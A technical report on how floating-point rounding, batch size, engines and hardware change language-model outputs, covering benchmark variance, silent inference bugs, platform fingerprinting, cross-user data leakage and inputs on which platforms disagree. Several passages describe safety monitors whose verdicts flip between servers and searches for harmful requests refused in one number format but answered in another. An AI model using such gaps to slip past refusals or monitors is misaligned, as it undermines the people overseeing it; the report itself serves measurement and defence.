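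These tasks were easy, and some probes classified up to 99 percent of the messages correctly. A safety monitor has to classify harder cases, which lie closer to its decision boundary, so Khatri expects its classifications to flip more often.

### From one changed token to a different text

The two BF16 runs had diverged by the 20th token in 25 percent of cases. A constant risk of about 1.4 percent per token would produce the same figure. At that rate, half of all replies would diverge by the 48th token, and almost no 1,000-token replies would match in full. The real rate varies, because some stretches of text leave little choice about the next word, but the calculation shows why longer replies are much less likely to match.

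Once two runs have chosen different tokens, rounding is no longer the main difference between them. Khatri found that internal values near the start of the model differed by about 0.3 percent while both runs were processing the same token, and by about 100 percent when the tokens differed. The rounding noise hardly grew as it passed through the model's layers. The instability arose when a tiny difference changed which token was chosen.

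The probes' verdicts flipped far more often when the text differed between runs. When a probe read the 20th token of the reply, its verdict flipped in 0.15 percent of cases where the two runs produced the same tokens and in 12.9 percent where they did not. In FP32, changing the batch size altered none of the tokens Khatri compared and none of 201,960 verdicts.

### The same test in twelve configurations

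In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change the test scores of four open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and they were allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are ordinary chat models, which answer more briefly, and they were allowed up to 2,048.

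Yuan and colleagues ran each model on five tests: AIME'24 (30 problems from a mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and three sets of programming tasks from LiveCodeBench (easy, medium and hard). They ran every test in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated all 12 configurations in each of three number formats, always with greedy decoding and the vLLM inference engine.

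The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations, in percentage points for accuracy and in tokens for length. The standard deviation for length is calculated for each problem and then averaged.

| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, BF16 | AIME'24 accuracy, FP32 | MATH500 accuracy, BF16 | MATH500 accuracy, FP32 | AIME'24 length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 |
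| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest effects as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length. Both numbers are standard deviations, so the gaps between the best and worst configurations were larger. FP16 reduced the variation in most cases, but the Llama-based reasoning model varied more on AIME'24 in FP16 (6.00 points) than in BF16 (4.60).

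The standard deviation of 9.15 points is large largely because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, so the standard deviation is a little under three problems. If the result on every problem were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so a much larger one is hardly possible. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model in the same configurations had a standard deviation of about one point.

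The text changed far more than the scores. In BF16, 99.6 percent of the Qwen-based reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed in at least one of the 12 configurations, and the first difference came at about the 65th token on average. In FP16, 86 percent differed, and the first difference came at about the 395th token on average. For FP32, the paper's body gives 2.2 percent, while the full results in its appendix give 5.8 percent.

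Nearly every answer changed, but accuracy moved by only about a point. Yuan and colleagues point out that swapping "the" for "that" doesn't necessarily affect whether an answer is correct. Two different derivations can also end in the same number.

With FP32, 24 percent of one reasoning model's answers and 30 percent of the other's still diverged on the hard programming tasks, though the standard deviation of their accuracy was only about half a percentage point. The chat models' texts generally varied less. Even in BF16, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same text in all 12 configurations on 14 of the 30 AIME'24 problems.

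Yuan and colleagues also tested which settings matter most. Token probabilities varied a little less with larger batches, and a little less on the L40S than on the A100. Using four GPUs instead of two usually increased the variation on the L40S but had no consistent effect on the A100. None of these trends appeared in the accuracy scores, probably because a flip depends on chance as well as on the amount of noise.

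#### Averaging over random samples

Many researchers test with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, run each problem several times and report the average. Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding adds variance to these averages too. With 16 runs per problem on AIME'24, the average score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 points across six configurations.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on greedy decoding. With 30 problems and 16 runs of each, random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. The Qwen-based reasoning model also varied by 1.2 points in FP32. With 64 runs, it varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small test. Rounding may do little more here than replace one random sample with another, and averaging over runs already accounts for that variation.

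The models in this work have 7 or 8 billion weights, and Yuan and colleagues caution that models with more than 70 billion may behave differently.

### Changing the engine

Yuan and colleagues used one inference engine. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, varied the engine instead. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion weights on five engines, always using one H100, FP16, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. Their reference was Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running language models.

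The biggest difference was 16.6 points, on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5 percent with the reference library and 61.9 percent with the engine Ollama. Three other engines came within 0.3 points of the reference, and the fifth, LMDeploy, scored 73.5 percent. It would be surprising if ordinary rounding put one engine so far below three others that nearly agree. Pape and colleagues trace some of the differences between engines to default settings for processing the logits, which a user can correct, and the others to numerical deviations caused by optimisations for speed.

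When Pape and colleagues repeated a test, most engines gave the same score every time, but vLLM's scores varied. For one 30-billion-weight model on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, they varied by about 2.6 points either way. The batch size was fixed at one, so changes in the batch didn't cause this. The cause may be prefix caching, in which an engine reuses the numbers it computed for the start of an earlier prompt. Pape and colleagues list it among the optimisations that make outputs diverge.

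Smaller software changes also alter a model's replies. When Verma (2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*) changed only the attention backend within a single engine, 39 to 55 percent of prompts got a different reply.

Developers often test a medical model on one GPU and then deploy it on several. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper that appeared in September 2026, compared the language model HuatuoGPT2-7B's answers to ordinary medical questions when it ran on one GPU and when the DeepSpeed framework spread it over two. The outputs differed on 12,409 of 48,622 exam questions from the MedQA collection (25.5 percent) and on 7,517 of 16,407 questions from webMedQA (45.8 percent).

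These rates are useful because they come from many unaltered questions, but they don't show how often a patient would get worse advice. Wang and colleagues counted differing outputs without judging which one was medically correct. They also changed the framework along with the number of GPUs, so some of the differences may come from settings rather than rounding.

For the paper's medical image results, Wang and colleagues instead searched deliberately for disagreements by slightly altering the images. They found disagreements for 21 to 43 percent of images with models that only classify pictures, and for 32 to 98 percent with models that answer questions about them. In one example, the model recognised an abdominal CT scan when run on one GPU but called it a chest X-ray when run on two. These rates show that images that cause disagreements exist close to ordinary ones, but they do not measure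 how often a hospital would come across one by accident.

The same caution applies to an earlier paper, *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), which searched for inputs that a model refuses in one number format and answers in another. The search found such inputs for 84.0 percent of the harmful requests tried when comparing BF16 with FP16, and for 99.5 percent when comparing 16-bit with 8-bit integers. A random search found them for 2 percent of requests on one model and for none on another. Two copies of a model run in the same format gave outputs that were identical to the last bit.

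### Rounding or a fault

When two systems give different answers, the cause may be rounding differences or a bug in one of them. Rounding is normal in correct software, while a bug makes the output wrong and an engineer can fix it.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (*EKKA*, 2026) studied "silent errors", which lower output quality without a crash or warning, in vLLM and SGLang. They searched the two projects' bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", and examined 70 closed issues.

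| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Framework, such as errors in scheduling or in recording GPU operations for reuse | 30.6% |
| Model code or its settings | 25.5% |
| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision, with no error in the logic | 19.4% |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, but they do fit a total of 98, with 19 for numerical precision, so Gu and colleagues apparently assigned more than one cause to some issues. The shares also cover only problems that someone noticed and reported. People rarely file a bug report about a harmless changed word, so rounding probably causes a much larger share of all differences between outputs than of the reported ones.

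In vLLM, one of these faults cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The replies still looked plausible. In one example, the reference library calculates the total for a food delivery order as $29. vLLM uses the same prices but adds the wrong amounts and gets $100. The developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was misusing a form of attention limited to a stretch of recent text.

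#### Measuring the difference

Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, looks for faults by comparing an engine with a reference library, one component of the model at a time. It has to allow for the fact that the two would differ slightly even if both were correct. It therefore runs the reference twice, in a 16-bit format and in FP32, and calculates a ratio:

error ratio = (distance from the engine's 16-bit output to the reference's FP32 output) ÷ (distance from the reference's 16-bit output to its own FP32 output)

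The ratio's denominator is the error that the 16-bit format normally causes in that component. If this is 0.010 and the engine's output differs from the FP32 result by 0.012, the ratio is 1.2, and rounding can explain the difference. If the output differs by 0.5, the ratio is 50, and something else is wrong. Ekka looks for the first component at which the ratio rises and stays high. On a set of real silent errors, it identified the faulty component at the first attempt in 80 percent of cases. It also found four new errors, which the developers confirmed.

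A simpler check is to look at the first token where two texts differ. If the top-ranked token there scored far higher than the next one, a fault is a more likely explanation than rounding.

Sometimes outputs differ because the inputs differ. Cooper and colleagues warn that a series of tests that runs past midnight can send the model different prompts before and after, presumably because the prompt template includes the date. The resulting differences in output look just like differences between GPUs, but even a perfectly consistent system would show them.

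Number formats can also cause outright failures. Gemma-3-4B produces internal values too large for FP16, which has a much narrower range than BF16. When Khatri ran the model in FP16, 80 percent of the stored results were not valid numbers and were excluded from the study.

#### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Some of the variation in quality looked random at first. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed the problems to three overlapping bugs and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, so the same complaint could have a different cause on each platform.

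The first two bugs were unrelated to rounding. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. Anthropic's status-page incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates this bug from August 5 to September 4 and notes that it became worse from August 29. In the worst hour it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second bug was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply.

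The third bug did involve rounding. Some steps in choosing the next token ran in a 16-bit format and others in FP32. The steps could therefore differ on which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. The incident report dates this bug from August 26 to September 5 and names Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 and, in a later update, Opus 3.

When ordinary rounding changes which token ranks first, the new one is almost as probable as the old. Here the software could discard the best token and choose a much worse one. The deviation was small and normal, but the program worked correctly only if two calculations of the same number matched exactly. Such a bug doesn't fit neatly into either category, and it is a good reason to check what depends on a small deviation before treating it as harmless.

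### What a published result should state

Most papers give too little information for a reader to tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the execution environment. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and examined about 35,000 machine learning papers. Verma reports from the same survey that researchers had run language models on their own systems in 9,018 of the papers. Among those that released no code, about 36 percent named the engine. Of the papers that did release code, a third did not list the software that the code needs.

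Verma argues that a score belongs to a model together with the whole process that produced it. Combining Verma's list with the settings that Yuan and colleagues varied, a result should come with:

- the exact version of the model, including any conversion to a smaller number format
- the inference engine and its version, and the attention backend
- the number format used for the computation
- the type and number of chips, and the batch size
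- the prompt template, the decoding settings and the limit on the length of answers
- the rule for finding and marking the final answer

The last two items can matter more than all the others, though they have nothing to do with rounding. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and found that it scored 93.18 percent when its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, but 0.08 percent when they were limited to 8, because the output was cut off before it reached an answer. Verma also marked one fixed set of answers using three rules for finding the final number in the text, and the score ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 percent.

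An average score can also hide changes in individual answers, as it did with the drone questions. In Khatri's experiment, 2.76 percent of the probes' verdicts at the 20th token changed between configurations, while accuracy moved by only 0.31 points. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Khatri recommends reporting how often two runs agree on each example. Such changes may not matter much for a benchmark score, but they matter to someone whose message a monitor blocks on one server and lets through on another.

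Yuan and colleagues advise researchers with enough compute to sample each problem several times and report average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. They recommend FP32 for a single run with greedy decoding.

### How large a difference between two models must be

Yuan and colleagues' standard deviations give a rough estimate of how far apart two models' scores must be before the configuration alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If each model has taken a test once, in configurations that may differ, and their scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(s₁² + s₂²). By the usual convention, the threshold is twice that. For the two reasoning models on MATH500 in BF16, it is 2 × √(1.04² + 1.59²), or 3.8 points.

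| Test | Two reasoning models, BF16 | Two reasoning models, FP32 | Two chat models, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 20.5 | 0 | 5.1 |
| MATH500 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 5.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 4.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

These are minimum values for models of this size. They are rough, because each standard deviation comes from only 12 configurations, and they don't include the variation due to which problems happen to be in the test. The zero for AIME'24 in FP32 means that the configuration made no difference to the score, but a lead of one problem out of 30 still might not show which model is better at mathematics.

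These values apply only if both models ran on the same engine. When Pape and colleagues changed only the engine, the gap between a model's best and worst scores was 3.5 to 8.6 points on GPQA, 2.6 to 5.7 on LiveCodeBench and 0.4 to 1.4 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K, the gap was below 0.4 points for three models, but 10.2 and 16.6 for the other two. If two papers used different engines, a lead of less than about 9 points on GPQA could come from the engines alone.

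Rankings are steadier than scores when the models' scores are far apart. Pape and colleagues ranked their five models on each engine and test, and the order matched the reference library's in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where Qwen3 4B answered one fewer question correctly than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (35.4 percent to 35.9). In the reference library, Qwen3 4B had scored higher, 35.9 percent to 33.3.

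## What outputs reveal about the hardware and software behind them

Fingerprinting means working out a system's hardware and software from its outputs. How well it works depends mostly on what the observer can see. Some services return only text, while others also return the model's scores. If a service names its model, an observer can run a copy on various machines and compare the outputs, but some services keep the model secret.

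### Early work on image classifiers

A camera's processing leaves faint traces in its pictures, which can help an investigator identify the camera. Drawing on this idea, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) asked in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* whether a neural network's outputs contain similar traces.

Schlögl and colleagues ran three small image classifiers on nine computers with ordinary processors, three of their own and six rented from Google and Amazon. They grouped together machines that gave identical outputs, which produced four groups on the simplest classifier and six on each of the other two. Two machines with Intel's Skylake processors, one at Google and one at Amazon, always gave identical outputs. Another Amazon machine, whose processor generation Amazon had not specified, matched a Google machine from the Broadwell generation on all three classifiers.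 An Amazon machine listed as Broadwell matched Google's on only one of the three. Schlögl and colleagues could not rule out that Amazon had supplied a newer processor than they ordered.

In one experiment, Schlögl and colleagues found that a fingerprint can reflect the machine that planned the computation rather than the one that carried it out. TensorFlow plans a model's operations before running them, and its version for small devices let them make the plan on one machine and run it on another. A given plan produced the same output on all three of their own machines, but plans made on different machines could produce different outputs even when run on the same machine.

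All of this required the classifier's confidence values, since the deviations rarely change a label. To get information from labels alone, Schlögl and colleagues altered pictures until they lay almost exactly on the decision boundary. They made 100 of these "boundary samples" for each classifier. The label depended on the processor for 48 percent of the handwritten digits, 12 percent of the pictures of clothing and 3 percent of the small colour photographs.

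*iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, searched for pictures that one of four processor families labels differently from the other three. The search started from 400 pictures for each classifier and succeeded for 70.5 percent of the clothing pictures and 28.25 percent of the colour photographs. It could not target a chosen family, but the successes covered all four, so repeated searches would find a picture for any of them.

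Schlögl and colleagues designed their test for cases where the owner of a model licenses it for certain machines with a secure billing device and wants to check that a customer isn't running it elsewhere. A dishonest customer who recognised the test pictures could send only those to the licensed machine, so the researchers kept the alterations to the pictures small enough that a person would not easily notice them.

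This work, now dated, covered only image classifiers on CPUs, and the observer always knew the model. The group's 2023 survey added GPUs, most of which produced unique outputs on the larger classifiers.

### When the observer knows the model and sees its scores

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models on GPUs. They were motivated by the case of a customer who pays for a service on an H100 but cannot check that the provider uses one. In their main experiments, the observer knows the model and can run it on every candidate platform beforehand.

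As the model writes short texts, the observer collects the scores it gives to the leading tokens. Each score is a binary number, and some of its digits are 1 more often on one platform than on another. A simple classifier learns these patterns from the reference copies and assigns new scores to the platform whose scores they resemble most.

The table shows how often it picked exactly the right combination.

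| What varied | Combinations | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Nvidia GPUs, two number formats, three attention kernels | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Two Nvidia GPUs, two formats, two attention kernels, two ways to divide the work among GPUs, all served by SGLang | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Four GPU types from Nvidia and AMD, two formats, with a 70-billion-weight model | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |
| Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips, two formats | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |

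The classifier recognised the nine BF16 combinations every time and the nine FP16 combinations 68 percent of the time on average, so all the errors behind its overall accuracy of 83.9 percent came from FP16. BF16 rounds more coarsely, so the deviations between platforms are larger and probably easier to recognise.

The SGLang result is the most relevant to real services. Zhang and colleagues ran SGLang, a standard inference engine, on rented GPUs and collected the scores through the same kind of interface that customers use. They could tell whether the GPU was an L40 or an A40, ignoring the other settings, with 98.5 percent accuracy.

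The last two rows are harder to interpret because the systems differed in more than their chips. The AMD system split the large model across two chips and two of the Nvidia systems split it across eight, and that difference alone changes the order of addition. The Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips also ran different software, each from the chip's maker. The classifier identified whole systems, so the results don't show how much the chip contributed.

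#### Platforms that compute identically

Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish Nvidia's RTX 8000 from its RTX 2080 Ti using image classifiers, because the two cards fell into one equivalence class. They could distinguish both from the A100. The RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti belong to the same generation and have a similar number of tensor cores. Changing the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, on one card made no measurable difference to the classifier they tested.

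Few pairs of different chips seem to be indistinguishable. *FloatDoor* (2026), a paper about backdoors, compares the internal values of a 4-billion-weight language model on 23 platforms, including GPUs, Google's TPUs, server processors and Apple's chips. Only two pairs were indistinguishable, one of Intel processors and one of AMD processors. An outside observer sees only the model's text, which can be the same even when the internal values differ, so outputs could distinguish no more pairs than this. The software also matters. Four Apple chips could be told apart when the model ran on their built-in GPUs, but not when it ran on their CPUs.

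Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same software on A100s at two cloud companies and got identical results, so a fingerprint can identify a type of GPU but not a particular card or the data centre that houses it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking the hardware could help expose a provider that keeps its GPUs in a location the contract forbids, but this could work only if the provider used a different type of GPU there.

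#### What a real service returns

Batch size also changes the scores, so Zhang and colleagues found they needed separate reference data for each common batch size. Cankaya ranks the sources of deviation roughly from largest to smallest: number format, attention implementation, GPU type, and a group that includes batch size and the number of GPUs sharing a model. Differences between two GPUs are often larger than differences between two batch sizes, but the effect of batch size is still too large to ignore.

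Most services don't return scores. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). Those services returned them for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the top 256 in several of their experiments. The values also fluctuate. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same single letter over two weeks, the log-probabilities varied around their averages from one request to the next. An observer would have to average over many requests, and could mistake a mixture of two GPU types for a third type.

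### When the model is unfamiliar

If a provider keeps its model secret, an observer can't prepare reference copies of it. The observer can instead train the classifier on other models and hope that a platform leaves similar traces whatever the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight open language models, but their classifier had the easier task of identifying which of four number formats a model was using, rather than which GPU. It was right more than 99 percent of the time on models included in its training data. On other models, its accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

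The spread in accuracy depends on which models were in the training set. The three tests with accuracies above 50 percent were all on versions of Qwen, and the training set included other versions of Qwen. The 22.7 percent accuracy came from the test on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the only tested model without a close relative in the training set. The classifier labelled nearly all of Phi's outputs as one format. Four tests are too few to be conclusive, but the results are consistent with the classifier having learned the characteristics of model families as well as those of number formats.

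Image classifiers gave better results. Zhang and colleagues trained on one classifier at a time, tested on several others, and measured success with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The average score across seven number formats was between 0.49 and 0.68, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The two 16-bit formats were the easiest to recognise, and FP32 was often missed completely.

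None of these tests identified a GPU from the outputs of an unfamiliar model. Changing the GPU usually alters the scores less than changing the number format does, so identifying the GPU is probably even harder.

### When the observer sees only text

In a chat window, a deviation is visible only if it changes a word. Wimbauer and colleagues showed in May 2026 that such changes often reveal information about the underlying hardware or software if the observer knows the model.

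They built 30 systems from four inference engines, six attention implementations and three GPUs (the H100, the A100 and the smaller L4). Not every attention implementation works with every engine, which left ten pairs of engine and attention implementation to run on each GPU. They tested three language models with 3 to 7 billion weights on all 30 systems.

Each system answered nearly 7,000 prompts of four kinds. Each kind was meant to exercise one stage of an engine's work, such as processing a long text in portions or reusing stored results. The researchers reduced every reply to a single number, such as one showing whether it contained the expected answer. They trained separate classifiers to recognise the engine, the attention implementation and the GPU.

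At temperature zero, the classifiers were always right for all three models. Wimbauer and colleagues point out that this is little more than looking up an entry in a list, because each system repeats its answers exactly and the classifiers had already seen all 30 systems. The more useful finding is that about 10 prompts were enough to identify the engine reliably, and 113 could identify all three components.

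At higher temperatures, the engine chooses tokens partly at random, so a single reply provides little evidence. The researchers therefore sent each prompt up to 50 times and combined the results, but accuracy hardly improved after 10 to 20 repetitions. The table gives the average accuracy for the three models.

| Component | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 25% |
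| Attention implementation | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 17% |
| GPU | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 33% |

The figures for chance assume that all options are equally common, which makes the attention results look a little better than they are. One implementation, FlashInfer, runs in 9 of the 30 systems, so always guessing it would be right 30 percent of the time. Several implementations work with only one engine, so someone who knew the engine and picked at random among the implementations that run on it would be right 40 percent of the time. The 46 percent at temperature 0.9 is not far above that.

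The averages also combine models with very different results. At temperature 0.6, the classifier identified the GPU 77 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, but only about half the time for the other two models.

#### What the observer has to know

The method assumes that the observer knows the model and the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before every conversation. Wimbauer and colleagues cite other work on how to discover them. When they replaced the standard system prompts with ones for particular applications, such as a travel guide, accuracy at temperature zero stayed at about 99.7 percent. The observer still knew the new prompts, so this doesn't show how accurate the method is when the system prompt is unknown.

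The observer also needs a reference copy of every candidate system. Anyone can build one for open models by downloading the engines and renting the GPUs, but this isn't feasible for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Wimbauer and colleagues write that fingerprinting may not be possible there. A classifier can only assign labels it was trained on, so it would mislabel a provider's private engine as a public one. When the researchers simulated this by leaving one component out of the training data, they could still identify the engine more accurately than they could identify the attention implementation or the GPU.

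Batch size affected identification less than it did for Zhang and colleagues. Wimbauer and colleagues trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests and tested on batches of 256, at temperature zero. They still identified the engine with 90 to 99 percent accuracy. They describe the overall loss of accuracy as marginal, which is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy was at least 94 percent for every component. But for Qwen3-4B, accuracy in identifying the GPU fell from 100 to 68 percent.

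Changing the temperature reduced accuracy much more. The classifiers trained at one non-zero temperature and tested at another identified the engine 38 to 49 percent of the time, the attention implementation 30 to 38 percent and the GPU 34 to 42 percent. The GPU result is close to guessing. An observer can often avoid this problem, because many services keep the default temperature and the variation between replies gives a clue to the temperature in use.

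The researchers ran all 30 systems themselves. A commercial service may handle one customer's prompts on several types of GPU, in batches whose size changes from second to second. The published tests don't show how much accuracy would remain under those conditions. Wimbauer and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that their estimate is conservative because they used small models, and larger models do more arithmetic and so accumulate more deviations.

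### What an attacker gains

For example, an attacker who knows that a service runs vLLM can look up *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The entry describes a flaw in how vLLM handles faulty images, which could let an outsider run code on the server when combined with a second flaw.

That flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Wimbauer and colleagues tested one version of each engine, and their version of vLLM, 0.15.0, already has the fix. Their results therefore don't show whether an attacker could tell a vulnerable installation from a repaired one. An update that includes new kernels may well be detectable, since Cankaya found that major updates to Nvidia's libraries changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. But fixing the code that reads images shouldn't change the arithmetic.

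Wimbauer and colleagues also mention a flaw in SGLang. According to CERT/CC (2026), an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, an attacker can exploit this one if the server loads a model file that contains malicious code. Someone who can only chat with the model can't make the operator load such a file, so knowing that the server runs SGLang is of little use to them without another means of access.

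Fingerprinting saves an attacker some searching but doesn't create a weakness. An attacker with a working exploit could also try it on many servers without first identifying their engines.

### What a customer gains

A customer who wants to check a provider is in a better position than an attacker. The customer wrote the system prompt and can often set the temperature to zero. If the service runs an open model, the customer can also rent the promised type of GPU elsewhere and prepare a reference copy of the model.

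The customer's question is harder to answer, because the customer wants to know the GPU, while an attacker mainly wants to know the engine, which is the easiest component to identify. At temperature 0.3, the text-only method identified the GPU 78 percent of the time. If 5 out of 100 providers secretly used a cheaper GPU, and the method were right 78 percent of the time for every provider, it would flag about 4 of those 5, but also about 21 of the 95 honest ones. Being flagged is therefore a reason to question a provider, but far from proof. At temperature zero the error rate is much lower, provided that the reference copy matches the provider's engine, attention implementation and settings.

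A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a software update by the provider or an engine that the customer has no copy of. A match is not conclusive either, because a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the right GPU, a problem that Schlögl and colleagues foresaw in 2021.

A provider could in principle also imitate another GPU's results. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia GPU to the last bit. The program would presumably be far too slow for a commercial service, but it shows that a fingerprint is evidence of how the arithmetic was done and only indirect evidence of which chip did it. Speed is harder to fake than numerical results. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a GPU completes set tasks, so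 that overseers can check it without trusting the machine or its owner.

### Hiding the fingerprint

A provider that wants to hide its platform can start by withholding the scores, as most services on OpenRouter already do. This removes the richest source of information about the platform, but honest customers also use the scores, for example to notice when a provider has changed its model.

Adding noise is another way to hide the platform. Zhang and colleagues suggest randomly flipping binary digits in the scores or slightly changing the inputs. Wimbauer and colleagues discuss adding noise to the inputs or the model's weights. To hide the platform from someone who reads only text, the noise has to be strong enough to change some answers that would otherwise be stable. Wimbauer and colleagues consider that acceptable for most everyday uses, but not necessarily for medical advice or the control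 of dangerous equipment. Such noise would also be unsuitable for applications that need the same answer every time.

They did not measure how much noise would be enough. Their results at higher temperatures give some indication, because choosing tokens at random also adds noise. This made the GPU and the attention implementation much harder to identify, but the engine could still be identified with 76 percent accuracy at temperature 0.9. An observer who repeats each prompt can average out much of the randomness.

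Limits on the number of prompts make it harder to average over repeated responses. Wimbauer and colleagues regard them as the easiest defence to introduce, though an attacker can get around them by opening several accounts. At a non-zero temperature, sending 113 prompts 10 times each takes more than a thousand requests, so a limit could slow the attack. At temperature zero, about 10 prompts can be enough to identify the engine, and a service with a limit that low would be unusable.

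The only complete remedy is to make outputs consistent across platforms. Determinism isn't enough, because a server that always gives the same answer is the easiest to identify. Wimbauer and colleagues think a uniform stack is feasible in research but unrealistic for commercial services, which choose different chips and software to suit their budgets, models and speed requirements. They conclude that the signal can't be eliminated in practice. Installing security updates promptly probably protects most providers better than keeping the engine secret, because it removes the flaws that an attacker would look up.

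### Hidden scores and other users' requests

Rounding can also expose information unrelated to the platform. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that if a service lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely, the returned tokens alone can reveal the model's exact hidden logits. Subtracting the highest logit before making the adjustment stopped the leak in their tests.

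Outputs can also leak information about other users' requests in the same batch, but published work shows this only under particular conditions. Cankaya found that, with ordinary settings, the number of other requests could change a result but their content never did. The risk arises when requests share a calculation that depends on what they contain. Some software speeds up inference by converting values to 8-bit numbers, and in certain configurations it uses one scale for the whole batch, so one user's text slightly affects another user's scores. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found such configurations in vLLM, SGLang, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, in some cases as the default. In the trials that finished within four hours, they recovered 99.6 to 100 percent of the tokens in another user's text. Their language models were tiny, with at most 135 million weights,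 each batch held only two requests, and the attacker knew the model and could see a score. They note that scores fluctuate in real services, which would make the attack harder. Using a separate scale for each token, as many engines already do, removes this leak completely. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated an earlier leak on a model with two layers. It depended on one way of distributing tokens among the parts of a model. Küchler and Petrov (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, consider an attacker who can alter a model's design so that it passes data between requests, and offer a check that can prove that the requests in a batch don't affect one another.

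## Inputs on which platforms disagree, and guarantees that fail in deployment

Because of rounding, two platforms that run the same classifier have slightly different decision boundaries, and a picture that falls between the two boundaries gets a different label on each platform. Ordinary pictures rarely fall in this narrow gap, but an attacker can search for one that does, much as Schlögl and colleagues did to identify processors and Wang and colleagues did with medical images.

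### Searching for disagreements between libraries

Möller, Pirch and colleagues tested how often such a search succeeds between pairs of linear algebra libraries. OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen and Intel's MKL ran on the same Intel processor. Apple's Accelerate and Nvidia's cuBLAS run only on their makers' chips, so comparisons involving either library also reflect differences in hardware.

The attacker in these tests knows the whole model and both libraries, and can run the model on each. The search moves a test picture towards the decision boundary in small steps until the two libraries label it differently. The result must be a valid picture, with only 256 possible levels for each colour value, which rules out most of the tiny adjustments that floating-point inputs would allow.

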